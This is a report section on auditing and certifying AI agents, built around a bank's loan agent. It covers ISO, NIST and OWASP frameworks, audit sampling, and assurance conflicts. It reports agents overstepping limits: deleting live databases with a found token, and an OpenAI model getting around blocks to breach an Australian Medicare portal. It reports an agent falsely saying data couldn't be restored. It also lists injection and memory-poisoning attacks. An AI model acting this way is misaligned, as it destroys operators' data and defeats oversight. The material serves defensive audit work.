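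A certificate is also worth less if the auditor helped build what it audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra rules for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). The final draft (ISO, 2025) bars these bodies from selling the companies they certify consulting on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and from doing their internal audits, even under another name. They may teach public courses and point out room for improvement, provided they don't recommend a specific solution. Between them, the members of the audit team must understand both the technology and the client's business.

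The draft also bases audit time on the number of people involved in the AI lifecycle, with factors to adjust it. This could work badly for agents, because a company that replaces staff with agents has fewer people and more to audit. For example, auditors who spent ten eight-hour days at a bank with 40 AI systems would have an average of at most two hours for each system.

Buyers should check that an accreditation body has approved the certifier. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page lists accreditations from British, Dutch and American bodies, but *ISO 42001 explained*, from another certifier, DQS, says the accreditation system is still being set up.

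### What a certificate tells a buyer about the loan agent

Suppose the bank buys its loan agent from a supplier that holds a certificate.

| The bank's question | What the certificate shows |
|---|---|
| Does it cover the team that built this agent? | Only if the scope statement includes that team |
| Does the supplier have a process for assessing risk? | Yes, within the scope |
| Did an auditor look at this agent? | Not necessarily, because auditors sample |
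| How often does the agent refuse people wrongly? | Nothing |
| Does hidden text in a payslip fool it? | Nothing |
| Is the current version the one that existed at the audit? | Nothing |
| Will the bank supervise it properly? | Nothing, because the certificate covers the supplier |

The scope of a certificate deserves the closest reading. The AIQI Consortium confirms that a single department can qualify. It also confirms that a new company can be certified before it is fully operational if its procedures are in place, so a supplier could hold a valid certificate before its agent has made any loan decisions.

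Model updates are a problem for annual audits because the supplier may replace the language model several times between surveillance visits. The AIQI Consortium finds no widely adopted standard that fully addresses whether a system performs consistently after it is retrained or its technology changes.

The bank can still use the certificate to ask for the statement of applicability, see which controls the supplier left out, and request the test results behind the controls it kept. ISO also allows a product certification scheme to reuse the management certificate, so the supplier doesn't have to undergo the same checks twice. To check the agent's refusal rate or resistance to hidden text, the bank needs such a product scheme, its own tests, or an assurance report on this particular agent.

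### NIST's four functions

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. It is voluntary and has no certificate. The two approaches are compatible, and ISO/IEC 42001 itself refers readers to NIST's framework for the roles people play in the AI lifecycle. NIST describes outcomes for a company to achieve and sorts them into four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and supports the other three.
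- Map establishes what the system is for, where it operates and whom it could harm.
- Measure tests and tracks the risks that mapping found.
- Manage decides which risks to treat first, what to do about them, and whether to use the system at all.

An example makes the functions easier to tell apart. While mapping the loan agent's applicants, the bank notices that 300 of the 2,000 a day are self-employed and have no payslips. It measures the agent on past applications and finds that 6% of its decisions about self-employed people are wrong, compared with 1% for everyone else. At those rates, the agent makes 18 wrong decisions a day about self-employed applicants and 17 about all the others. The overall error rate is 1.75%, which looks tolerable, so the bank would have missed the problem if it had never mapped who applies.

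Until the bank has fixed the agent, it manages the risk by sending self-employed applicants to staff. This takes 12 clerks, each handling 25 applications. Governance determines who may decide that 12 clerks are too expensive and accept the 6% instead. NIST's framework would lead the bank to ask who has that authority, but it doesn't specify who should.

### What NIST has published on agents in 2026

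Like the OCC, NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, because of the executive order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September. NIST's earlier documents keep their wording.

NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gave the agency's agent work a common name in February. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. It's a programme of work, so a company can't comply with it.

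Identity has received the most attention. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper made up largely of questions, such as how a company should identify agents in its systems and which metadata an agent's identity needs. A good answer would let the credit bureau see which agent is making a request, for which bank and about which applicant. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

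In August, NIST used those comments to write a blog post about weak practices, many of which it said have been problems in identity management for decades. Booth (2026) followed in October with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, had already reached version 1.0 in March.

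The control overlays could eventually be the most useful to a bank. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay selects controls from it and adapts them to one kind of system. For instance, the catalogue already has a control for least privilege, which an overlay for agents could require a company to apply to each tool separately. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. So far, NIST has released only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which includes conventional scorecards.

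NIST (2026) has also drafted a taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, which would give banks and suppliers common terms for contracts and test reports.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a finished document from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

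Its definition of a "control incident" covers only cases where an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed, and those actions compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. Splitting a 15,000-euro request into three loans to avoid review could qualify. If the loan agent obeys hidden text in a payslip, an attacker directed it, so the bank has a different kind of security incident. Misreading a salary isn't a control incident either. A bank that adopted the definition unchanged would miss most of the loan agent's likely failures.

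| Work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Final since 2023, voluntary |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Programme launched on 17 February |
| Agent identity concept paper | Comments closed on 2 April; NIST held a session on next steps on 10 November |
| Identity blog posts | Published on 27 August and 27 October; not formal guidance |
| Overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems | Proposed, no draft published |
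| Overlay for predictive AI | Annotated outline from January, for discussion |
| Taxonomy of attacks (SP 2400-102e2026) | Initial public draft from 9 November; comments close on 18 December |
| Incident practices | Version 1.0 from October, voluntary |

### The OWASP list at work

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the bank to identify its risks itself, and the OWASP list includes ten that a security engineer can test for. The examples and checks below are invented for the loan agent.

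| OWASP risk | How it could happen at the bank | A technical check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text changes the task from assessing to approving | Keep document text away from the model that releases money |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent queries the credit bureau 400 times about one applicant | Set a quota per application |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent keeps a manager's access after helping with one large loan | Issue credentials that expire with the case |
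| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An update to a document-reading tool contains malicious code | Accept only versions that the bank has checked |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script hidden in an uploaded spreadsheet | Open files in isolation, with no network access |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false note that one employer's payslips need no check stays in memory | Clear the memory after each applicant |
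| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker resends an old "approved" message | Sign messages and accept each one only once |
| 8. Cascading failures | The bureau goes offline and later steps treat missing debts as zero | Stop the case when data are missing |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A fluent summary persuades a clerk to approve a bad 20,000-euro loan | Show the clerk the bank statements before the summary |
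| 10. Rogue agents | An agent told to raise approvals starts avoiding the checks | Enforce the limits in software that it can't change |

The list fits quite easily into the ISO process. The bank can enter the ten risks in its risk assessment and add the matching checks to its statement of applicability. The certification auditor can then ask specific questions, such as whether a message sent twice fails the second time. Without a list like this, the bank could conform to the standard with a risk assessment that mentions only "cyberattack".

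OWASP's list is mainly about security, however, and doesn't estimate how often each risk occurs or what it costs. If the agent misreads an honest applicant's salary and refuses her, the error doesn't fit any of the ten risks well. The bank needs its own risk register for such errors, with its own figures for their frequency and cost.

### Does a certificate help with the AI Act?

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system that meets a harmonised European standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This gives companies a strong reason to follow these standards, though authorities can still show that a system doesn't meet the requirements. The presumption applies only once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*.

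An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create this presumption. The name may cause confusion, because the European standards bodies have adopted the text as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, and SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute, published its edition in May. Adoption as a European standard doesn't make it a harmonised standard for the Act.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing separate standards for that purpose, because the Act regulates individual systems while ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations. Their draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, went to public enquiry in October 2025, and other projects cover areas such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set its own objectives and leave out a control if it justifies doing so. A provider can't opt out of the Act's logging or human oversight requirements in the same way, and it must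 judge risk by the harm to people's health, safety and rights.

The bank can reuse the policies, impact assessments and internal audits from its ISO work as evidence, but it still has to show that this loan agent meets each applicable article.

### Is certification worth having?

Certification appeals to buyers mainly because it saves them work. A bank comparing five suppliers gets five statements of applicability based on the same 38 controls, instead of having to interpret five sets of incompatible answers to its own questionnaire. An outside auditor has also visited each supplier. The bank can write the certificate into the contract, requiring the supplier to report a suspension and allowing the bank to leave if the certificate lapses.

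Research on older standards gives some support. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. Companies chose whether to adopt the standard, so better management may explain part of the difference. The injury result is more relevant to agents because it concerns harm that the standard didn't directly target.

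The first objection is that companies can produce the paperwork without changing how they work. An eight-week route to a certificate makes this plausible, although an honest auditor should notice when staff can't explain their own procedures.

Slow revision is another weakness. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years, so the first review of ISO/IEC 42001 could come as late as December 2028. A supplier that replaces its model every two months would have gone through 30 models by then. General clauses go out of date more slowly than technical ones, and the bank can add a new attack to its risk assessment as soon as it learns of it, but the certificate won't show whether the bank has done so.

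The most serious problem is probably that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. ISO/IEC 42006 stops the auditor from selling advice to the same client, but the client can still switch to another auditor. The best evidence on this comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. When plants chose and paid their auditors, the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

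Pollution is easier to measure than the quality of a company's AI management, so false reports may be even harder to catch in an ISO audit. Banks that buy from the same supplier could copy the experiment by choosing the auditor at random from a list of accredited bodies, sharing the fee, and paying a second auditor to repeat part of the work.

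## How auditors test an agent

A certification auditor checks how a company manages AI. The company's internal auditors can also test the controls on a particular agent, because they have access to its records and systems. In *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?*, Loupe (2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. Some of those assessments may cover only the paperwork. Klokner (2026) reports in *AI in the Audit Room* that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal audit often finds errors only after they have reached the board, a regulator or the public.

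### Setting the scope

Suppose the bank's internal auditors examine the loan agent's work from January to June, about 360,000 applications. The audit covers everything that affects a decision, from the language model and its instructions to the staff who handle larger loans. BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* also recommends controls on input data, because the quality of an AI system's output depends heavily on it. The auditors therefore include the uploaded documents and the credit bureau's replies.

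Auditors need to decide in advance what counts as a wrong decision. One workable definition is a decision that two experienced loan officers, reviewing the same documents independently, would both have made differently. Without a definition, the lending department can dispute every error the auditors find.

Next, auditors check that the list of applications they sample from is complete. If the bank's website received 360,000 applications and the agent's log contains 359,400, a sample from the log can't include the missing 600, which may well be the ones that went wrong.

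### Design and operation

Auditors test a control's design by working out whether it would prevent or catch the problem if it worked as described. They test its operation by looking for evidence that it worked that way throughout the audit period.

A control can pass the test of its design and fail the test of its operation, or the reverse. If the payment system blocked every loan above 5,000 euros that lacked staff approval, the limit operated as intended. Its design is still weak if an applicant can take out three loans of 5,000 euros without approval. A rule that someone must investigate every alert within an hour may be well designed, but it failed in operation if nobody opened the alerts for two weeks in April.

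Goli (2026), an engineer at Capital One, writes in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* that security teams can say what an agent is allowed to do, but asks whether they can prove what it did. A list of permissions is evidence only of how the agent's controls were designed.

A statement from the agent's owner that a control works is the weakest evidence. A record is better, especially if the auditors take it from the system themselves. Repeating the control and comparing the results is usually best.

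For ordinary software, auditors often test an automated control once for each type of transaction, because a fixed rule gives the same result every time. After that, they only need to confirm that nobody has changed the program. This works for the 5,000-euro limit but not for the language model, which may treat two identical payslips differently.

### What the professional bodies ask for

Auditors had no single standard method for AI in 2024, according to ISACA's *Audit and Assurance Guidance for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0*. The most detailed guidance since then comes from COSO, a US body funded by five accounting and auditing associations. Many companies use its internal control framework for financial reporting.

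COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) applies that framework to eight types of AI use, including agents that carry out tasks in several steps. For these agents, COSO wants a named steward for each process, tests on unusual cases, a simulation of each routing change before it goes live, and approval of configuration changes by more than one person. It also lists records an auditor can ask for, such as the rules for where each case should go, simulation results and change approvals.

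The loan agent also reads documents, which COSO treats as a separate type of use. In one COSO case, a legal team's tool found contract clauses accurately in clean PDFs but did much worse on scanned faxes. An update to the supplier's text-recognition software later reduced the tool's accuracy, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. The bank's auditors should therefore test photographed payslips separately from digital ones.

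COSO also defines when a company "relies" on AI in a financial reporting control. For a loan above 5,000 euros, the bank relies on the agent if a clerk approves the loan after reading only the agent's summary. The bank then needs to keep a record of the prompt, settings and model version, and have a reason for its choice of which cases to check. If the clerk instead recalculates the income from the bank statements, the bank can keep less evidence about the agent.

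KPMG's *COSO Releases Gen AI Roadmap* (2026) says COSO's frameworks set authoritative expectations, while guidance like this only helps companies apply them. An auditor therefore shouldn't fault the bank just because it lacks one of the listed records.

ISACA's *The Growing Challenge of Auditing Agentic AI* concentrates on identity. The article, which is by a security practitioner and isn't an ISACA standard, recommends that companies register an agent like any other account, record who or what started each action and why, and keep the agent's logic under version control. In one hypothetical case, a bank's agent gives itself extra permissions for 30 minutes. The auditors find a log entry giving task completion as the reason, but no request or human approval. They can look for such cases by matching every change in the agent's permissions to an approval. The article also recommends logging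 the agent's intent and the options it rejected, which is harder because a reasoning trace may omit what drove the decision.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is less specific about agents. The IIA (2024) expanded its AI auditing framework to cover generative AI and language models, and included a checklist for assessing how an organisation governs and uses AI. *AI Framework Support Tools* adds four questionnaires about the work of the audit committee, the board, management and the risk function. These help an auditor plan, but the auditor still needs to test managers' answers. In a June webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), the IIA urged auditors to start thinking about agents even if they weren't in that year's audit plan.

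In The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities*, Nancy Hom of the insurer MetLife describes workshops in which auditors practise scoping an audit and testing controls on a real AI use case.

### Testing six controls

The table shows how the auditors might test six of the loan agent's controls. COSO, ISACA and the IIA don't prescribe these particular tests.

| Control | Evidence | Test |
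|---|---|---|
| Access | Permissions that the auditors export from each system, and every change to them since January | Compare them with the approved list; in a test copy, use the agent's account to request the record of someone who hasn't applied |
| Approvals | Approval and payout times for every loan above 5,000 euros | Search for payouts that came before the approval, or approvals by staff who lacked the authority |
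| Logs | The agent's log and the bank's payment ledger | Trace 60 payouts from the ledger to the log, and 60 from the log to the ledger |
| Change control | The model version behind each decision, change requests and test results | Match every version in the log to an approved change; replay past cases on the old and new versions |
| Monitoring | Every alert, with the time someone opened it and what they did | Feed a burst of wrongful refusals into a test copy and time the response |
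| Shutdown | Records of earlier drills and a list of the agent's credentials | Trigger the stop and count what continues |

The auditors trace payouts from the ledger to the agent's log to find payments that the agent never logged, and from the log to the ledger to find payments that never went out or went out in the wrong amount.

Software can run the approvals test on every large loan, so auditors don't need a sample. The same is true of any control that compares two recorded facts. But someone has to reread a payslip to check whether the agent read it correctly.

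**Replaying cases.** To replay a credit application, the auditors run it again in a test copy of the system with the original documents, credit bureau's reply, instructions and model version. If they use today's bureau reply instead, the decision may differ only because the applicant has since paid off a debt. COSO recommends that companies keep prompts, outputs, settings and model versions for uses with a significant impact. These records make a replay possible unless the supplier has withdrawn the old model, in which case the auditors can only examine the records.

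Auditors should replay each case several times. If the agent refused an applicant but approves her in six of ten replays, chance played a large part in her refusal. That is worth reporting even if a loan officer could defend either decision.

In a poll by ISACA (2026), only 43% of respondents had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. Trying to replay ten old refusals would take little effort and show the bank whether it could do so.

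**Triggering the stop.** A stop that works in a test copy may fail in the live system, so the auditors arrange a live test with the lending department at a quiet hour. They record when someone gives the command, when the last payment goes out and what happens to each unfinished application. They also check whether any session stays open after the bank cancels the agent's credentials. If sessions last an hour, the agent could decide roughly 83 more applications after everyone believes it has stopped.

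### How many cases are enough?

Auditors commonly check 25 to 60 instances of a control that operates many times a day. If they pick 25 of the agent's decisions at random and find no errors, that is much weaker evidence of the agent's reliability than it seems.

If the agent gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that n random cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditors find no errors in 25 cases, they can rule out only error rates above about 11% at 95% confidence, because those rates would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. An agent that gets 1% of its decisions wrong, or 20 a day, would pass this audit 78% of the time (0.99²⁵).

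| Random cases, all correct | Error rate that could still exist | Wrong decisions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 226 |
| 59 | 5% | 99 |
| 299 | 1% | 20 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of cases auditors need to check is three divided by the error rate they want to rule out. A clerk who checks 25 cases a day would need 120 working days to check 2,995, and even then the agent could be making two wrong decisions a day.

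These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss half of them, 59 cases with no detected errors rule out only error rates above about 10%. Even if they miss none, finding one error in 59 cases means the true rate could be almost 8%. Auditors who want to rule out error rates above 5% and still allow for one error need 93 cases, and they should choose that number before they start. If they extend the sample only when they dislike the result, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

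A sample of all applicants can also miss a problem that affects a small group. In the earlier example, the agent got 6% of its decisions about self-employed applicants wrong and 1% of the rest. A random sample of 25 cases would include about four self-employed applicants and have a 64% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 59 cases from the self-employed alone would have a 97% chance of containing at least one. Auditors therefore need separate samples for groups such as the self-employed or applicants who upload photographed payslips.

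### When the model changes

A sample of decisions is evidence only about the version of the agent that made them. Suppose the auditors check 59 random cases from January to June and find no errors, but the supplier replaced the language model ten days before the end of June. Only about three of the 59 cases come from the new model. Three cases without errors can't rule out an error rate of 63%, so the auditors know very little about the agent the bank now uses.

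The older cases are still useful if the new model behaves much like the old one, but the auditors need evidence that it does. They can replay the bank's 1,000 test applications on both models and compare the decisions. They should also run the old model twice, because some decisions will change by chance. If two runs of the old model differ on 5 applications and the new model differs from the old one on 40, the update has probably changed how the agent decides. The auditors then have to read the 40 files to learn whether the decisions got better or worse.

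COSO also asks for sampling after a change and for periodic retests. The bank could test continuously by having staff check 20 random decisions every day, which takes about two hours at six minutes each. If staff found no errors after a model update, the bank could rule out an error rate of 5% within three days, 1% within 15 days and 0.1% within 150 days. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, staff would check only 1,200 cases per version, too few to rule out a rate of 0.2%, or four wrong decisions a day. For rarer errors, the bank has to check every case automatically, for example by comparing the name on the receiving account with the applicant's.

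KPMG's *The Agentic Opportunity* (2026) favors real-time monitoring over retrospective auditing. The bank needs both, because someone has to check that the monitoring works. Under the three lines model, the lending department should run the daily checks and the internal auditors should test them.

KPMG also wants internal auditors to act as advisers from the design phase onward. An auditor involved that early could catch the three-loan loophole before launch. But under the profession's standards, auditors are presumed to lack objectivity about any activity they were responsible for in the past 12 months. Auditors may advise the lending department to add a limit per applicant, but if one of them chooses the limit, someone else should audit it.

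### Writing the report

For each problem, the audit report describes what the auditors found, which requirement the bank missed, the cause, the effect, and who will fix it by when. The loan agent's report might contain these findings:

- Forty applicants took out several loans within a week and borrowed 340,000 euros in total without staff approval. The limit worked as designed, but the design covers only single loans. The head of consumer lending will add a limit per applicant by the end of August.
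- The bank approved and tested two of the three model updates. It noticed the other one 11 days late, after 22,000 decisions. Here the design was sound but the control didn't operate, so the bank will block any model version that lacks an approval.

The report should state that the auditors found no errors in 59 decisions, but also that the agent could have made nearly 100 wrong decisions a day and that most of the sample came from a model the bank no longer uses. The report goes to the board's audit committee, and US examiners might ask for it too, since the OCC's framework lists internal audit among its sources of assurance.

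### What outside assurance covers

If a bank buys its agent from a supplier, the bank's auditors may have no right to inspect that supplier. The bank can instead ask the supplier for a report from an outside accounting firm. Large accounting firms have sold reports on technology controls for years and are now extending them to AI. PwC, for example, launched a service called Assurance for AI in 2025.

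Outside the United States, firms mostly do this work under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements. American firms use the attestation standards of their professional body, the AICPA. Both are general standards with no tests for agents, so the result depends on the criteria the accountant measures the agent against. If the criteria require only that the supplier has a fail-safe switch, a clean report doesn't show that the switch works within a minute.

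The accountant can provide reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the accountant collects enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as that the controls operated effectively. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and concludes only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Reasonable assurance is a high level but not a guarantee, and neither level corresponds to a fixed error rate for the agent.

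A buyer is most likely to receive a SOC 2 report, which US audit firms issue on a supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the supplier chooses whether to include the accuracy of its processing. The report can also leave out the supplier's own suppliers, including the company that runs the language model. It doesn't normally state how often an agent wrongly refuses people. The most useful part of a Type 2 report is the list of tests and failures, which a buyer should read before the auditor's opinion.

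### When the same firm designs and checks

The large accounting firms sell work at every stage. KPMG recommends ten controls for agents, and Deloitte proposes a system for approving them. Deloitte also offers to serve as a client's internal audit department (*Internal Audit Services*), and the same website advertises AI engineering and assurance. COSO's guidance has an author from EY, although it states that his views aren't necessarily the firm's.

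A firm that designed the loan agent's fail-safe switch and then gave assurance on it would have a self-review problem, because reporting a failure would embarrass the firm and might expose it to a claim. The firm may also hesitate to criticise a client that buys much more consulting than assurance.

Independence rules forbid the most obvious conflicts. The international ethics code for accountants bars a firm from making management decisions about anything it gives assurance on, and requires it to remove or reduce threats to its independence, such as reviewing its own work. The rules for a company's financial auditor are stricter. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars the auditor of a listed company from designing its financial information systems or running its internal audit. EU law places similar bans on the auditors of banks, including a ban on designing internal controls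 over financial information.

These rules apply to particular clients, so they don't cover some conflicts of interest. A firm could advise 50 banks to adopt its list of controls and then give assurance to another bank that had adopted the same list. It wouldn't be reviewing its own work for that bank, but it would have little incentive to conclude that the list was incomplete. Business ties with AI companies can also create conflicts. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, so it has some commercial interest in the reputation of OpenAI's models, even when its assurance client is a bank.

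The firms reply that they check each new engagement for conflicts, keep the teams separate and turn down work that would break the rules. They also argue that auditors need colleagues who build these systems. An auditor who has never built an agent might not think to look for open sessions after a shutdown, so assurance teams do need engineers. But a firm can employ engineers without selling the same client both the design and the audit of an agent. EY planned to separate its audit and consulting businesses, partly to free the consultants from independence rules, but abandoned the plan in 2023.

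The simplest protection is for the bank to hire a different firm for assurance and ask what that firm earns from the agent's supplier and from the developer of the agent's language model.

### Auditors' own use of AI

In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the roughly 440,000 Australian dollars it had charged for a government report. The report reviewed an automated system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. The government department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

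This case shows that a large firm's review process can miss errors that anyone could find by looking up the references. It was a consulting failure, so it doesn't show how often audit reports contain such errors. A bank could protect itself by picking a few findings in any outside report and asking to see the evidence behind them.

John Romano of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told The IIA that some internal audit departments have begun to use agents themselves to compare invoices with purchase orders, check the approvals and summarise the results. An auditor's agent could also re-examine thousands of loan decisions, which would make the larger samples affordable. But language models often make the same mistakes, so people would have to recheck some of the cases on which the auditor's agent and the agent being audited agree.

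Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported in June 2025 that the six largest audit firms had procedures for approving automated tools, including those that use AI, before auditors used them, but didn't formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, reported in July 2024 that the firms it spoke to used generative AI mainly for administration and research, and that staff remained responsible for the work. Auditors' use of AI has grown since then, so a bank should ask an outside firm which parts of the audit its tools perform and how often people find mistakes in the tools' work.

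## Agent failures tested against the recommended controls

Real failures show which controls companies had left out and which ones agents got past. The parties involved have given their own accounts of three cases from 2026: a deleted company database, a breach of an Australian government portal, and a security hole in McKinsey's own AI platform. In each case, the recommended controls might have prevented the harm, limited it or only recorded it.

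### A coding agent deletes live data

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, found one in an unrelated file and sent the delete command. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

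The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, as Crane confirmed in a 27 April message quoted by Tom's Hardware. The main harm was therefore a weekend of disruption rather than permanent data loss.

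PocketOS had written rules for the agent, a separate staging environment and backups. The rule the agent later quoted forbids destructive git commands, which act on a program's stored code history, unless the user asks for them. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover storage volumes. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing". IMDA wants companies to enforce approval through the system for the same reason.

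The two companies disagree about whether customers can restrict Railway's tokens. Crane says they can't, and that nothing warned him that the token PocketOS had created to manage web domains could also delete volumes. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious. PocketOS's token had access to the whole account.

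Both men may be partly right, because the token limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works but not what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for domains on its live service, a token limited in this way might still have been able to delete the live volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion.

This case also shows a gap in the access test described for auditors. The test starts from the agent's own account, but PocketOS's agent used a token that nobody had given it. Auditors should therefore search every file the agent can open for stored passwords and tokens, and check what each one allows.

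### Separation, approval and backups

In the best-known earlier case, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the technology investor Jason Lemkin. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes first. Replit's chief executive said the deletion should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), the company then began separating test and live databases automatically, made data easier to restore, and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

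Separating test and live systems would probably have prevented the Replit deletion. PocketOS already had a staging environment, but the token also worked outside it. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Companies therefore need separate credentials for test and live systems, and preferably separate accounts, so that no token works on both.

Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message or email. (He also suggests typing the volume's name, which an agent could easily do.) Companies rarely delete a live database, so confirmation requests would be too rare to cause the fatigue that GovTech found among its developers. A message that named the live database would probably have prevented the deletion. Crane also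 cites Cursor's promises of human approval and guardrails against destructive commands, but he doesn't say which approval settings PocketOS used, so it's unclear whether Cursor's safeguards failed or were off.

Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them, but its programming interface did not. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a delay could have reduced the weekend of disruption to perhaps an hour. Railway has since added one. A delay is the most convincing of the possible remedies because it works whatever the agent was trying to do, even if nobody expected the mistake.

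Crane complains that Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so one command removed both. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable. More than 30 hours later, though, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. A bank should practise restoring its backups and time the process. If the loan agent's bank had to rely on a three-month-old copy, it would lack records of about 180,000 applications.

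KPMG's fail-safe switch would probably have been too slow, since a single command did all the damage. Cancelling the agent's own credentials wouldn't have disabled the token it found. A rehearsed fallback, as in McKinsey's contingency plans, would have helped the rental companies. For example, each could have kept a daily list of the next day's bookings.

Afterwards, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession, listing the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, for the same reasons that a reasoning trace is. Lemkin's agent told him he couldn't restore his data, but he restored it himself. After a failure, a company should check the logs and test the backups before it believes what the agent says about the cause or about whether the data can be restored.

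### An agent breaches a government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked an internal model to research public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the model met repeated blocks and found a way around them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

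Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor because the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026), OpenAI's models had reached the systems of four agencies that month, not only the portal.

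The delay worried the government at least as much as the breach. Information Age's timeline, based on documents tabled in parliament, shows where the time went (in Australian dates):

| Period | Days | What was happening | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach | Live alerts |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency | A duty to notify quickly |
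| 10 to 15 September | 5 | The agency found the email and confirmed the flaw | A contact who responds at any hour |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), it then wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account. That is a poor reason to wait, because the flaw stayed open and someone else could have used it. A two-line warning on 12 August would have been more useful to the agency than a full account a month later.

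A requirement to give notice within 15 days of discovery, like the AI Act's for most serious incidents, would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days.

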